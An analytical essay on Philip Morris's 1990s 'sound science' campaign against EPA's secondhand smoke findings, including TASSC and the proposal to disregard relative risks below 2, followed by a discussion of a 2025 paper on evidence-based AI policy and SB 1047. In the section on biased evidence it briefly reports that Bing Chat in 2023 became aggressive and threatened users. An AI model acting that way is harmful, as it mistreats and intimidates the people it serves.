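# Tobacco's "sound science" campaign and the demand for evidence-based AI policy

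## Secondhand smoke and Philip Morris's campaign for "sound science"

Secondhand smoke is the smoke people breathe from other people's tobacco, both from the burning end of a cigarette and from what smokers exhale. The tobacco industry and government reports of the 1980s and 1990s called it environmental tobacco smoke, or ETS. By the end of 1992, US health authorities had concluded that it causes lung cancer. Philip Morris, the cigarette company, responded with a public relations and lobbying campaign for "sound science", which it ran largely in secret through the 1990s. The campaign aimed to raise the standard of proof for health regulation.

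People still debate how much evidence a regulator needs before acting, most recently over artificial intelligence. In 2025 the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" can delay regulation much as the tobacco industry's appeals to missing evidence once did. They drew on other parts of tobacco's history and did not cite the main study of the Philip Morris campaign, so they did not themselves compare that campaign to AI policy.

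### Measuring a small risk

Most of the fight over secondhand smoke was about relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 12 in every 10,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people, the relative risk is 1.2, so the exposed group's rate is 20% higher. A relative risk of 1 means the rates are the same. A small relative risk can still mean many deaths if nearly everyone is exposed.

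Any study covers only a sample of people, so chance will push its result above or below the true value. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval around the result. They compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, provided that nothing except chance has distorted the results. When the whole interval for a relative risk lies above 1, they call the increase statistically significant. Small studies give wide intervals. Suppose one finds a relative risk of 1.2 with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8. That result is consistent with no effect and also with an 80% increase in risk, so a result that is not significant does not show that the exposure is harmless.

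The interval also accounts only for chance. Smokers' wives might eat worse than other women (a confounder), or some women who say they never smoked might have smoked. Neither possibility would be much of a worry with a relative risk of 10, but with a relative risk of 1.2 it is reasonable to ask whether such errors explain the result.

### What researchers knew by 1993

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published a study that linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. According to Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, participants in regulatory hearings on smoking restrictions cited it more often than any other study. In 1986 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in adults and respiratory problems in children. He added that separating smokers from nonsmokers within the same airspace reduced exposure but did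 not end it (National Cancer Institute, 1999). The National Academy of Sciences independently reached similar conclusions that year.

In December 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provoked Philip Morris with a risk assessment titled *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking*. The agency classed secondhand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, meaning a known cause of cancer in humans, and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year through lung cancer. Only 15 other pollutants had that status, including asbestos, radon and benzene.

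EPA judged that it could place secondhand smoke in Group A even without studies of secondhand smoke and cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer, and the risk rises with dose even at low doses. Secondhand smoke contains the same carcinogens, and nonsmokers demonstrably absorb it. EPA then reviewed 30 epidemiological studies, which typically looked at women who had never smoked and compared those who had married smokers with those who had married nonsmokers. Both groups breathed other people's smoke at work and in public, so EPA expected any difference between them to be small.

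| What EPA examined | Studies with data | Studies showing increased risk | Statistically significant | Probability of so many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband ever smoked | 30 | 24 | 9 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Most heavily exposed wives | 17 | 17 | 9 | under 1 in 10 million |
| Risk rising with exposure | 14 | 14 | 10 | under 1 in a billion |

Nine of the 30 studies reached statistical significance at the usual 5% level, when only one or two would be expected to do so by chance if secondhand smoke had no effect.

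EPA pooled the 11 US studies and estimated a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.19 for women whose husbands had ever smoked, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35. For the most heavily exposed women, the estimate was 1.38 (1.13 to 1.70). Critics pointed out that none of the 11 studies showed a significant overall increase on its own, and they accused the agency of choosing a 90% interval over the customary 95% to get the answer it wanted. In *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), EPA replied that seven of the 11 studies had fewer than 45 cases. It defended the narrower interval by arguing that, given what was already known about smoking, any effect on lung cancer was very likely to be harmful, which justified testing in one direction only. The choice of interval seems to have mattered less than the dispute suggests, since the pooled 95% interval is roughly 1.02 to 1.39, still above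 1.

Bias is a better objection than chance, because tiny probabilities rule out only chance. An error common to all 30 studies could make their results just as consistent. EPA had adjusted the relative risks downward to allow for smokers who passed as nonsmokers. As evidence that diet didn't explain the results, it pointed to Japan, where people ate little fat but studies still showed risk rising with exposure. The industry also argued that journals prefer significant results, so reviewers never see the null ones. Bero calls this argument invalid, since about a fifth of the published peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking had non-significant findings. That goes too far, because some null results could be published while others are not. But 21 of EPA's 30 studies were non-significant in the overall comparison, which would be unlikely if journals had filtered out such results. Together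 with the chemistry, the studies made a strong case, but the relative risk was near 1.2, small enough for the industry to keep disputing it.

### How the campaign came to light

At the time, outsiders could see the industry's criticisms but not who was organising them. Whistle-blowers began circulating internal tobacco documents in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the companies settled a suit by Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, and then signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The two settlements made millions of pages of internal documents public.

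Elisa Ong, then a medical student at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine there, used these files to reconstruct the campaign. Their paper, *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"* (2001), concluded that Philip Morris had used lawyers and public relations firms to build a "sound science" programme in the United States and Europe, recruiting other industries and issues to hide its role. The European arm promoted "good epidemiological practices", standards for population studies under which regulators would have disregarded relative risks below 2. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* includes their statement that the company had gone beyond creating doubt to "attempting to change the scientific standards of proof".

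The industry's internal papers are very good evidence of what it was attempting, because executives were writing to each other and not to the public. They are also good evidence of who paid and who was in charge. For example, Bero describes a study that the industry set up to support its criticisms of Hirayama. Japanese investigators were its public face, but the industry's law firm, Covington and Burling, managed the project, and an industry consultant eventually published it as sole author. One of the Japanese investigators, who had kept the original data, later reported that the published analysis had left out data that did not support the industry's argument.

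The internal papers can't establish on their own how the campaign affected policy. A memo proposing to stop smoking bans doesn't show whether a given city would have passed its ban without the memo. Many of the papers are also sales pitches by consultants, who had good reason to promise a lot. The record is incomplete too. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks, in a panel within Bero's chapter, report that British American Tobacco had redacted all the documents whose titles promised detail on one of its key regulatory proposals. They judge that the Philip Morris campaign failed to overturn EPA's classification but kept its validity in doubt until 2002, which delayed protective laws. That is plausible, particularly because the industry won a court case against the assessment on procedural grounds in 1998, but it is an inference from the course of events that the internal papers alone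 would not support.

### Building TASSC

In February 1993 Ellen Merlo, a senior vice president at Philip Morris, wrote to the company's chief executive: "Our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". Merlo also wanted to keep states, cities and businesses from banning smoking. DeSmog collects the memo, among others, in *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)*, its profile of the group that Philip Morris went on to create.

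For this work the company hired APCO Associates, a Washington public relations firm, on a retainer of $37,500 a month plus expenses. Philip Morris's usual firm, Burson-Marsteller, had already drawn publicity for setting up a "smokers' rights" group for the company, as Rampton and Stauber recount in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*. APCO was a less conspicuous choice, although its founder, the law firm Arnold & Porter, had represented Philip Morris since 1963, according to Tobacco Tactics' *APCO Associates*.

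APCO warned Philip Morris that industry spokespeople were not always credible messengers, however strong their arguments. It proposed a national coalition that would look like a grassroots movement. The coalition's working name, the Restoring Integrity to Science Coalition, was later changed to The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, or TASSC. The planners included "The" in the acronym because the initials without it were ASSC. Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, became chairman, and the budget set aside $5,000 a month to pay him.

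The surviving launch plan, APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993), dated 15 October, set out three goals. APCO would make target audiences more aware of "unsound science" in public policy, teach them what such science cost, and prepare the ground for a grassroots mobilisation "to assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states". APCO's first listed criterion for choosing launch cities was whether Philip Morris planned activity in that state in 1994.

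APCO planned to launch TASSC outside Washington and New York to "avoid cynical reporters from major media", and expected its messages to be challenged less in smaller markets. Likely opponents concentrated on the big cities, so launching elsewhere would also limit the counterattack. In each city, the firm would arrange visits with at least three or four reporters, chosen partly for their ability to file a story containing TASSC's key messages. Members would get an "empowerment kit" with suggested copy for opinion pieces. Carruthers would get a day of intensive media training, and TASSC's leaders would get a handbook on handling crises.

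APCO offered three versions of the launch. The full version took Carruthers to eight cities and included a media training guide, which the firm offered only at what it called the "$100K level" of funding. A six-city version without the guide cost $74,700, including APCO's $47,000 fee, and a three-city tour cost about $59,100. The firm proposed to measure success by reporters reached, articles run, calls received and members gained, none of which would have shown whether the law or scientists' beliefs had changed.

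These were small sums for a cigarette company. The following year, Rampton and Stauber report, Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for TASSC.

### Other industries as cover

A Philip Morris strategist had written that EPA's credibility was "defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS alone", so the company needed support from the agency's other opponents. APCO said TASSC's purpose was to "link the tobacco issue with other more 'politically correct' products", and the launch plan included trade press articles to recruit members from agriculture, chemicals, food additives and biotechnology. The June 1993 list of supporters, which DeSmog reproduces in part, includes a few academics and many small firms, among them a feed mill in Sioux Falls and a recording studio in Las Cruces. Exxon, General Motors, Dow Chemical and Procter & Gamble also came to support the group.

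When Carruthers began his tour in December 1993, with stops including San Diego, Dallas and Denver, the advance news releases were about asbestos removal, dioxin and limits on radon in drinking water. Many later releases did not mention tobacco. When secondhand smoke did appear, it was one item in a list. One TASSC advertisement cited Koop, the former Surgeon General, in defence of the apple pesticide Alar, then denied that studies had shown that secondhand smoke causes cancer, although Koop's own 1986 report had concluded that it does.

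Chemical and oil companies had their own disputes with EPA, and many people sincerely thought the agency regulated on weak evidence, so not every supporter was a front for Philip Morris. This made the coalition useful, because its complaints were partly genuine and a reporter who checked them would have found real people making them.

Philip Morris took care to hide its role in TASSC. John Boltz, a media manager at the company, supplied a list of sympathetic reporters but did not telephone them. "We thought it best to remove any possible link to PM," a colleague explained. If journalists asked, the company would not deny being a corporate member or sponsor, but it would not say how much it had given. If they asked whether it had created TASSC as a front group, its prepared answer began "No, not at all". When a Denver radio station asked who was paying, Carruthers replied, "We don't want to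 be caught being a crusader for a single industry".

### Who wrote the reassuring reviews

The industry also needed scientific literature to cite, and it had been paying for some since long before TASSC. Policymakers usually read review articles rather than 30 epidemiological studies, and the reviews of secondhand smoke reached conflicting conclusions.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. They tested whether methodological quality, peer review, the disease in question, the year of publication, or the author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion that passive smoking is not harmful. Only the industry ties did, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

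An odds ratio as large as 88.4 can differ greatly from the ratio of probabilities. Suppose that 10% of unaffiliated authors' reviews had found no harm, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Affiliated authors would then be about nine times as likely to find no harm. The phrase "about 90 times more likely" in Bero's own later chapter treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

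The interval is very wide, as one would expect from 106 articles, but even its lower end is a huge association. The result for quality is much less certain. Its odds ratio was 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so Barnes and Bero could not have detected even a fairly strong link between poor methods and reassuring conclusions. They also could not tell whether money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have paid people who already agreed with it. Either way, the author's affiliation was informative to an official reading the reviews, if the official could find it out. Bero and colleagues had earlier examined articles on secondhand smoke from published symposia, about half of which had tobacco industry sponsors. Only 22% of these articles disclosed their funding, compared with 60% of articles in scientific journals.

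## The proposal to disregard relative risks below two

TASSC complained about "unsound science" in the United States without telling officials how much evidence would be enough. In Europe, Philip Morris proposed a specific threshold in its "good epidemiological practices" (GEP), under which relative risks below 2 would be disregarded. The relative risks from secondhand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, according to *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science. A government that adopted the rule could have accepted both figures as accurate and still found no epidemiological grounds for acting.

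### From the chemical industry's draft to Philip Morris's

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, drafted the first version of GEP, and Philip Morris modified it. Bero reports that tobacco companies also worked with chemical, petroleum, plastics and chlorine firms to criticize how agencies assess the risks of low doses.

According to SourceWatch's *GEP (SGDoc 1998)*, a wiki page about Philip Morris's files, the company asked its staff in March 1994 what they thought of GEP. Helmut Reif, a director in Switzerland, seems to have been lukewarm, but he suggested that once a standard existed, the company's consulting scientists could use it to object credibly to the next unwelcome study. If SourceWatch has read the exchange correctly, GEP could be useful to the company even if no government adopted it. In October 1994, a non-profit group called Federal Focus held a conference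 on epidemiological standards at Lansdowne, Virginia, with 19 participants.

Seminars on GEP followed in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China, the last of them in 2000. They looked independent because they involved other industries and issues, but Ong and Glantz found that Philip Morris was connected to every one. That does not show that the company controlled them, and some of the epidemiologists who attended presumably wanted better epidemiology.

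Philip Morris expected the campaign to do better in Europe than in the United States, because European officials had not yet addressed secondhand smoke to the same extent. According to Smith, Gilmore and Fooks, in their panel within Bero's chapter, the company lobbied for mandatory criteria that a study would have to meet before policymakers could officially consider it. Officials normally give a weak study little weight, but under this proposal they would have had to disregard any study that failed the criteria.

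British American Tobacco (BAT) studied the Philip Morris campaigns closely, and from 1995 it considered lobbying for its own requirement, "structured risk assessment". BAT's managers, at least, favoured this method because of the result they expected from it. A BAT document from that year predicted that a legal requirement to use it would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" that rested on claims about risk.

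### The European study

GEP was aimed at a large European study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, had begun in 1988. Philip Morris feared that the study would lead to more restrictions on smoking in Europe, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*, which drew on documents that Ong and Glantz had gathered. In a 1993 memo the company listed delaying the study's progress or release among its aims. Earlier studies had mostly pointed to a relative risk near 1.2, so if officials accepted a threshold of 2 before the IARC results came out, they would probably disregard the study's findings.

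The results came out in October 1998 as *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer*. Researchers at 12 centres in seven countries had interviewed 650 people with lung cancer and 1,542 without, none of whom had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives. They reported odds ratios, which are very close to relative risks when a disease is as rare as lung cancer is among nonsmokers.

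| Exposure to secondhand smoke | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From a spouse | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.44 |
| At work | 1.17 | 0.94 to 1.45 |
| In childhood | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.96 |

The risk was 16% higher for people whose spouses smoked and 17% higher for people exposed at work, but neither increase was statistically significant. Before publication, a press article about the leaked results had presented them as showing that secondhand smoke was harmless. The World Health Organization and IARC called that interpretation "false and misleading". It spread anyway, and in Bangladesh BAT sent the article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements.

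The interval for spouses is compatible with no effect and with a 44% increase in risk. EPA's pooled estimate from the US studies, 1.19, is well within it. If the estimate had stayed at 1.16, the researchers would have needed a little over twice as many participants for the interval to exclude 1.

Adding participants would not have raised the results to the threshold of 2. The upper ends of the two adult intervals, 1.44 and 1.45, are already far below it, and a larger study would have narrowed the intervals further. If the true relative risk is 1.2, better data will only make it more certain that the risk is below 2, so the threshold would have required officials to disregard the evidence however good it was.

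### What a relative risk of 2 means

The number does have a respectable use, in court. If RR is the relative risk, then for every case among exposed people that would have happened anyway, there are RR − 1 extra ones. The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure accounts for, called the attributable fraction, is therefore

(RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 1.2 this is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. At 1.3 it is 23%, and at 2 it is exactly 50%.

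In an American civil suit, a plaintiff generally has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness, a probability above 50%. If a court knows only that the plaintiff was exposed and fell ill, the attributable fraction is a rough estimate of that probability, and it exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit over birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The estimate is rough because a plaintiff may have had a much heavier exposure than average, or the exposure may have made the illness come earlier than it otherwise would have.

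Relative risk is only one of the numbers a regulator needs to estimate how many people would stay well if exposure fell. In a hypothetical case, ten million people breathe a pollutant, and without it 10 in every 100,000 of them would die of a certain disease each year. A relative risk of 1.2 raises annual deaths from 1,000 to 1,200, so the pollutant kills 200 people a year. Another pollutant triples the risk for 10,000 people with the same baseline. It raises annual deaths from one to three, so it kills two people a year. An official who disregarded relative risks below two would count the second pollutant's two deaths and ignore the first's 200.

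If the families of all 1,200 people in the larger group sued, each would have a 17% chance of being right about the cause, and all of them would lose under this test, although 200 were right. That may be tolerable in court, where a judge has to decide whether one defendant owes something to one plaintiff, but a regulator does not need to know which 200 families were right.

The gap is wider still for heart disease, which is far more common than lung cancer in nonsmokers. A 30% increase in a common disease means many more deaths than a 20% increase in a rare one, and the rule would have excluded both. It would also have made it impossible to show that any other widespread exposure with a small effect causes disease. Ong and Glantz concluded that Philip Morris's version of GEP would have made this impossible for other environmental toxins in general, which is an overstatement because some toxins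 more than double the risk to the people exposed.

Neff and Goldman (2005) describe a broader version of the problem in *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert*. They accept that health regulation should rest on evidence, but argue that pressure for "sound science" lets interested parties demand ever more data and review "for the sole purpose of delaying" protective standards. It is usually hard to prove that delay is the sole purpose, but the BAT document and the 1993 Philip Morris memo come close.

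### The case for caution about small risks

Even so, there is good reason to distrust a relative risk of 1.2, because an ordinary confounder can produce the whole effect. Suppose that secondhand smoke is harmless but some feature of diet doubles the risk of lung cancer. If half of smokers' wives eat that way and only a quarter of other wives do, the average risks of the two groups will be 1.5 and 1.25 times the baseline, a ratio of 1.2.

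Hidden smokers are a worse problem. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so a woman who falsely says she never smoked is more likely to have a husband who smokes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of the supposed never-smokers married to smokers really smoke, compared with 1% of those married to nonsmokers, and that smoking multiplies the risk by 10. Researchers would then find a relative risk of about 1.17 even if secondhand smoke did nothing. IARC's researchers got the same figure for the workplace.

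The industry's complaint about publication bias also has some merit. Bero reports interviews with investigators showing that studies of secondhand smoke took about two years longer to publish when their results were not significant. A review of the literature at any given time will therefore somewhat underrepresent studies without significant results. Bero recommends that reviewers look for unpublished data and update their reviews periodically.

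The IARC study also found that people who grew up with smokers had a 22% lower risk of lung cancer. This result was statistically significant, unlike the two adult results, but hardly anyone believes that childhood exposure protects against lung cancer. The result may be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons, or to people with cancer remembering their childhoods differently. Whatever the reason, a good study produced an apparent effect of about this size that was very probably not real.

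These problems justify suspicion of a single small relative risk, but not a cut-off, because researchers can estimate how large each bias is likely to be. People misclassified as never-smokers are probably mostly light or former smokers. If their risk is three times the baseline rather than 10 times, the error in the example above produces a relative risk of only 1.04. EPA had already lowered its estimates to allow for such people. The industry commissioned its Japanese study to support the argument about misclassified smokers, and the published conclusion changed when one of the original investigators analysed the full data.

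Researchers can also exclude the studies most open to confounding and see whether the effect disappears. Patient Care Online's *Passive Workplace Tobacco Smoke Boosts Lung Cancer Risk* reports an analysis that pooled studies of smoke at work and found a relative risk of 1.24. When the researchers dropped six studies with crude estimates, the relative risk was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.38). For the most heavily exposed workers it was 2.01 (1.55 to 2.60). Some bias could remain, but it could explain these results only if it persisted without the weakest studies and also grew with exposure. Under Philip Morris's rule, officials would have had to disregard the overall estimate but accept the one for heavy exposure, which was only 0.01 above the cutoff.

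UCSF stresses Ong and Glantz's point that a proper assessment of a toxin considers all the evidence, including evidence from outside epidemiology. A relative risk of 1.2 deserves a lot of doubt for a substance with no known way of causing cancer, but much less for secondhand smoke, which contains the carcinogens that give smokers lung cancer.

Much of what the industry's allies proposed was sensible. In 2001 the public health researchers Jonathan Samet and Thomas Burke considered Federal Focus's related criteria for judging epidemiological studies largely good practice, but objected to their intended use. This helps explain why the campaign could attract honest scientists. An epidemiologist could agree with nearly all the criteria without asking what would happen to a study that didn't meet them.

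### A complaint about anti-tobacco activists

Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, a commentary in *Epidemiologic Perspectives & Innovations*, argued that anti-tobacco activists had become a larger threat to epidemiology than the industry. The journal had asked for papers on organised interests that abuse epidemiology. All the submissions with new stories concerned anti-tobacco activists, and the journal published two of them, by James Enstrom and Michael Siegel. Phillips adds that the journal also learned of cases involving industry and government, but nearly all of these had already appeared in print, which makes the pattern in the new submissions less striking.

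Carl Phillips, then at the University of Alberta, discloses in the article that part of his funding came from the smokeless tobacco industry, on terms that gave the funder no influence over the work. He lists remaining able to get industry grants among his competing interests. His research promoted smokeless tobacco as a safer substitute for cigarettes, and he says that activists tried to end that research and that his faculty voted to forbid him to take the industry's money.

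The funding is a reason to check his claims, and some of them hold up. Phillips ridicules assertions that secondhand smoke in public places causes 10%, 40% or 60% of all heart attacks. With a relative risk of 1.3, the share could not exceed 23% even if everyone were exposed, so the two higher figures are not credible. A figure of 10% would require a little over a third of people to be exposed, which is high but not absurd. By Phillips's account, other anti-smoking activists shut Siegel out for challenging exaggerated claims about secondhand smoke and the heart. This case also carries weight, because Siegel was a well-known anti-smoking advocate without industry funding. Phillips also reports that Samet urged people at an epidemiology conference to boycott a session that Enstrom was hosting.

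Some of Phillips's other claims are wrong. He places the industry's serious misdeeds "thirty or forty years ago", but the GEP seminars had ended only seven years before he wrote. He says that researchers can demonstrate a risk of disease only at the highest levels of exposure, but the pooled workplace studies show a risk overall. He also concedes that the health evidence, together with people's dislike of breathing smoke, is enough to justify banning smoking in indoor public places. Activists' exaggeration was a real problem for epidemiology, but even on Phillips's view it did not make those bans a mistake.

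### What the campaign achieved

Philip Morris did not get its rule in Europe. Ong and Glantz found no EU resolution on GEP by late 2000, and Smith, Gilmore and Fooks knew of none when they later wrote their panel for Bero's chapter. BAT got further by asking for something less obviously about tobacco. It worked with the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, to recruit large oil, chemical and pharmaceutical companies. Their lobbying contributed to changes in the EU treaty in 1997 that obliged the European Commission to consult widely and to minimise the burden of new policies on business. BAT managers called this "an important victory". These duties did not set a standard of proof, however, and Smith and colleagues thought it too early to judge the success of either company's campaign.

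In 1998 the industry won a ruling from a federal judge in North Carolina, who struck down the lung cancer findings of the EPA report. Bero describes the grounds as procedural, and the judge did fault the agency for not consulting the industry properly. But the judge also criticised the agency's selection of studies and its change of confidence interval, so the industry could present the ruling as a scientific defeat for the agency. In 2002 an appeals court set the ruling aside because the report was not a final agency action that courts could review, so it did not decide whether the judge's scientific criticisms were right.

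Congress also passed two laws the industry had wanted. The data access law of 1998 made data from federally funded research available to anyone who filed a freedom of information request. The Data Quality Act of 2000 required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, to write government-wide guidelines on the quality of the information agencies release. Both passed as amendments to large spending bills, with no hearing, committee review or debate. Internal papers show that the tobacco industry planned to commission a poll, brief the media and mobilise fishing companies and waterworks to lobby their representatives, while hiding its own role.

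Neither law set a minimum relative risk, and access to data is good in itself. Access to the original data exposed the industry's Japanese study. However, the data access law would not have covered that study, because it applied only to government-funded research. A company could obtain and reanalyse a federally funded scientist's data while keeping its own private.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science", which, like the Data Quality Act, set government-wide standards for the research that agencies use. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *We need sound policy informed by science*, objected that the order had more to do with politics than with improving science, since it directed agencies to drop policies from the Biden years. That objection does not depend on a link to tobacco, and the order's similarity to the Data Quality Act would not by itself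 establish one.

The documents are good evidence that the tobacco industry influenced the two American laws, though Bero's chapter is not consistent about how much. In the main text, Bero says the industry's efforts drove them, while Smith and colleagues credit Philip Morris with "some success". Delay is harder to show. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments "probably" delayed the EPA report, but also says some of the criticisms were valid and improved it. California's environmental agency went ahead regardless, and in 1997, at the height of the campaign, it published a broader assessment that answered the industry's objections to the EPA report and covered heart disease as well as cancer. To measure the delay, researchers would have to compare when smoking bans arrived in places where the industry pressed these arguments hard and in similar places where it did not.

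## What "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues

In 2024, politicians, investors and researchers argued that AI rules should rest on stronger evidence than anyone yet had, though the AI debate has produced no threshold as exact as Philip Morris's. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that some rules are how a government gets evidence. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object when rules on transparency and accountability are postponed for being "not evidence-based".

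### Whom the paper answers

Much of the dispute concerned a California bill, SB 1047, which covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps against any danger they found. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called these duties "modest and straightforward" in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Developers would also have had to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm, and could have been liable if it happened.

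On 15 August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Casper and colleagues quote the letter's statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Newsom, 2024).

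The paper's quotation from that message makes Newsom seem more demanding than he was. Casper and colleagues insert "we need" in brackets before a phrase about risk management "rooted in science and fact", but Newsom was describing work that experts were already doing. He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". One of his main objections was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The same day, he ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophes, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

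Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. He did not say how much research would be enough to understand the marginal risk.

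The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, as evidence. Their book *AI Snake Oil* calls such estimates meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate against. But in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they concede that by the time concrete evidence arrives "it may be too late". A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology appears to quote them as favouring policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". Some of the rules that Casper and colleagues propose could meet that condition.

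Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, and a group of 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, that wanted a "high evidentiary standard" before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complain that the group's milestones for research and policy, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. But they call the whole coalition diverse and warn against a "one-dimensional view" of it.

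The warning is sound, because these people disagree even about what the evidence shows. Helberg said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, Lofgren said there was ample evidence of such discrimination and that the bill ignored it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### Why the existing evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues argue that officials who rely on the available evidence will miss some risks, because that evidence is not a representative sample. Developers keep much of the relevant evidence private. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind it. Officials who wanted evidence about such failures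 would have had to ask Microsoft, which had little reason to provide it.

Some of AI's effects are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a language model insulting a demographic group, and developers can train it not to. The model may still associate different groups with different traits, which is harder to detect. Standard benchmark tests are not much help. In a study that Casper and colleagues cite, Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capabilities. This difficulty doesn't always favour industry, though, since many of AI's benefits are hard to measure too.

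A good safety record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. If each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety. But Challenger is an awkward example for the paper, because NASA's managers had evidence of the danger and discounted it. Engineers had found damage to the type of seal that failed after earlier flights, and some warned against launching in the cold.

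Casper and colleagues think AI researchers are too similar to one another. Most are white or Asian English-speaking men, so they may overlook risks that matter elsewhere, such as in India, with its caste system and 22 official languages. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethics. Casper and colleagues infer that the field may produce more evidence of benefits than of harms. That is plausible, but Birhane and colleagues recorded what researchers said they valued and did not check whether their findings about harm were wrong.

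Finally, much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. The blog version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that companies sometimes engage in "safety washing" in their papers, presenting research as a contribution to safety when it is not especially useful for that.

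This evidence is weaker than the evidence on tobacco. Barnes and Bero showed that authors with industry ties reached different conclusions about passive smoking. Casper and colleagues show that AI researchers have industry ties, but not that researchers with these ties reach more reassuring conclusions. Some company research has helped the case for regulation. Wiener answered Lofgren's complaint about missing evidence partly by citing OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models.

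### Rules that limit and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. The paper doesn't conclude that governments should assume the worst, and it grants that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. For process regulation, however, it says "the exact opposite applies", because the rule supplies the missing knowledge.

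For example, suppose officials see a 10% chance that a product will do $100 billion of damage, and a ban would cost $20 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a ban is not worth it. Now suppose a reporting rule would reveal for certain whether the product is dangerous. Officials would then ban it only if it is, which would cut the expected cost from $10 billion to $2 billion. The rule is therefore worth up to $8 billion, even though the current evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

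The rule would be useless if officials already knew the answer, so uncertainty strengthens the case for it. It would also be useless if the reports were uninformative or officials ignored them. Casper and colleagues offer little direct evidence on either point.

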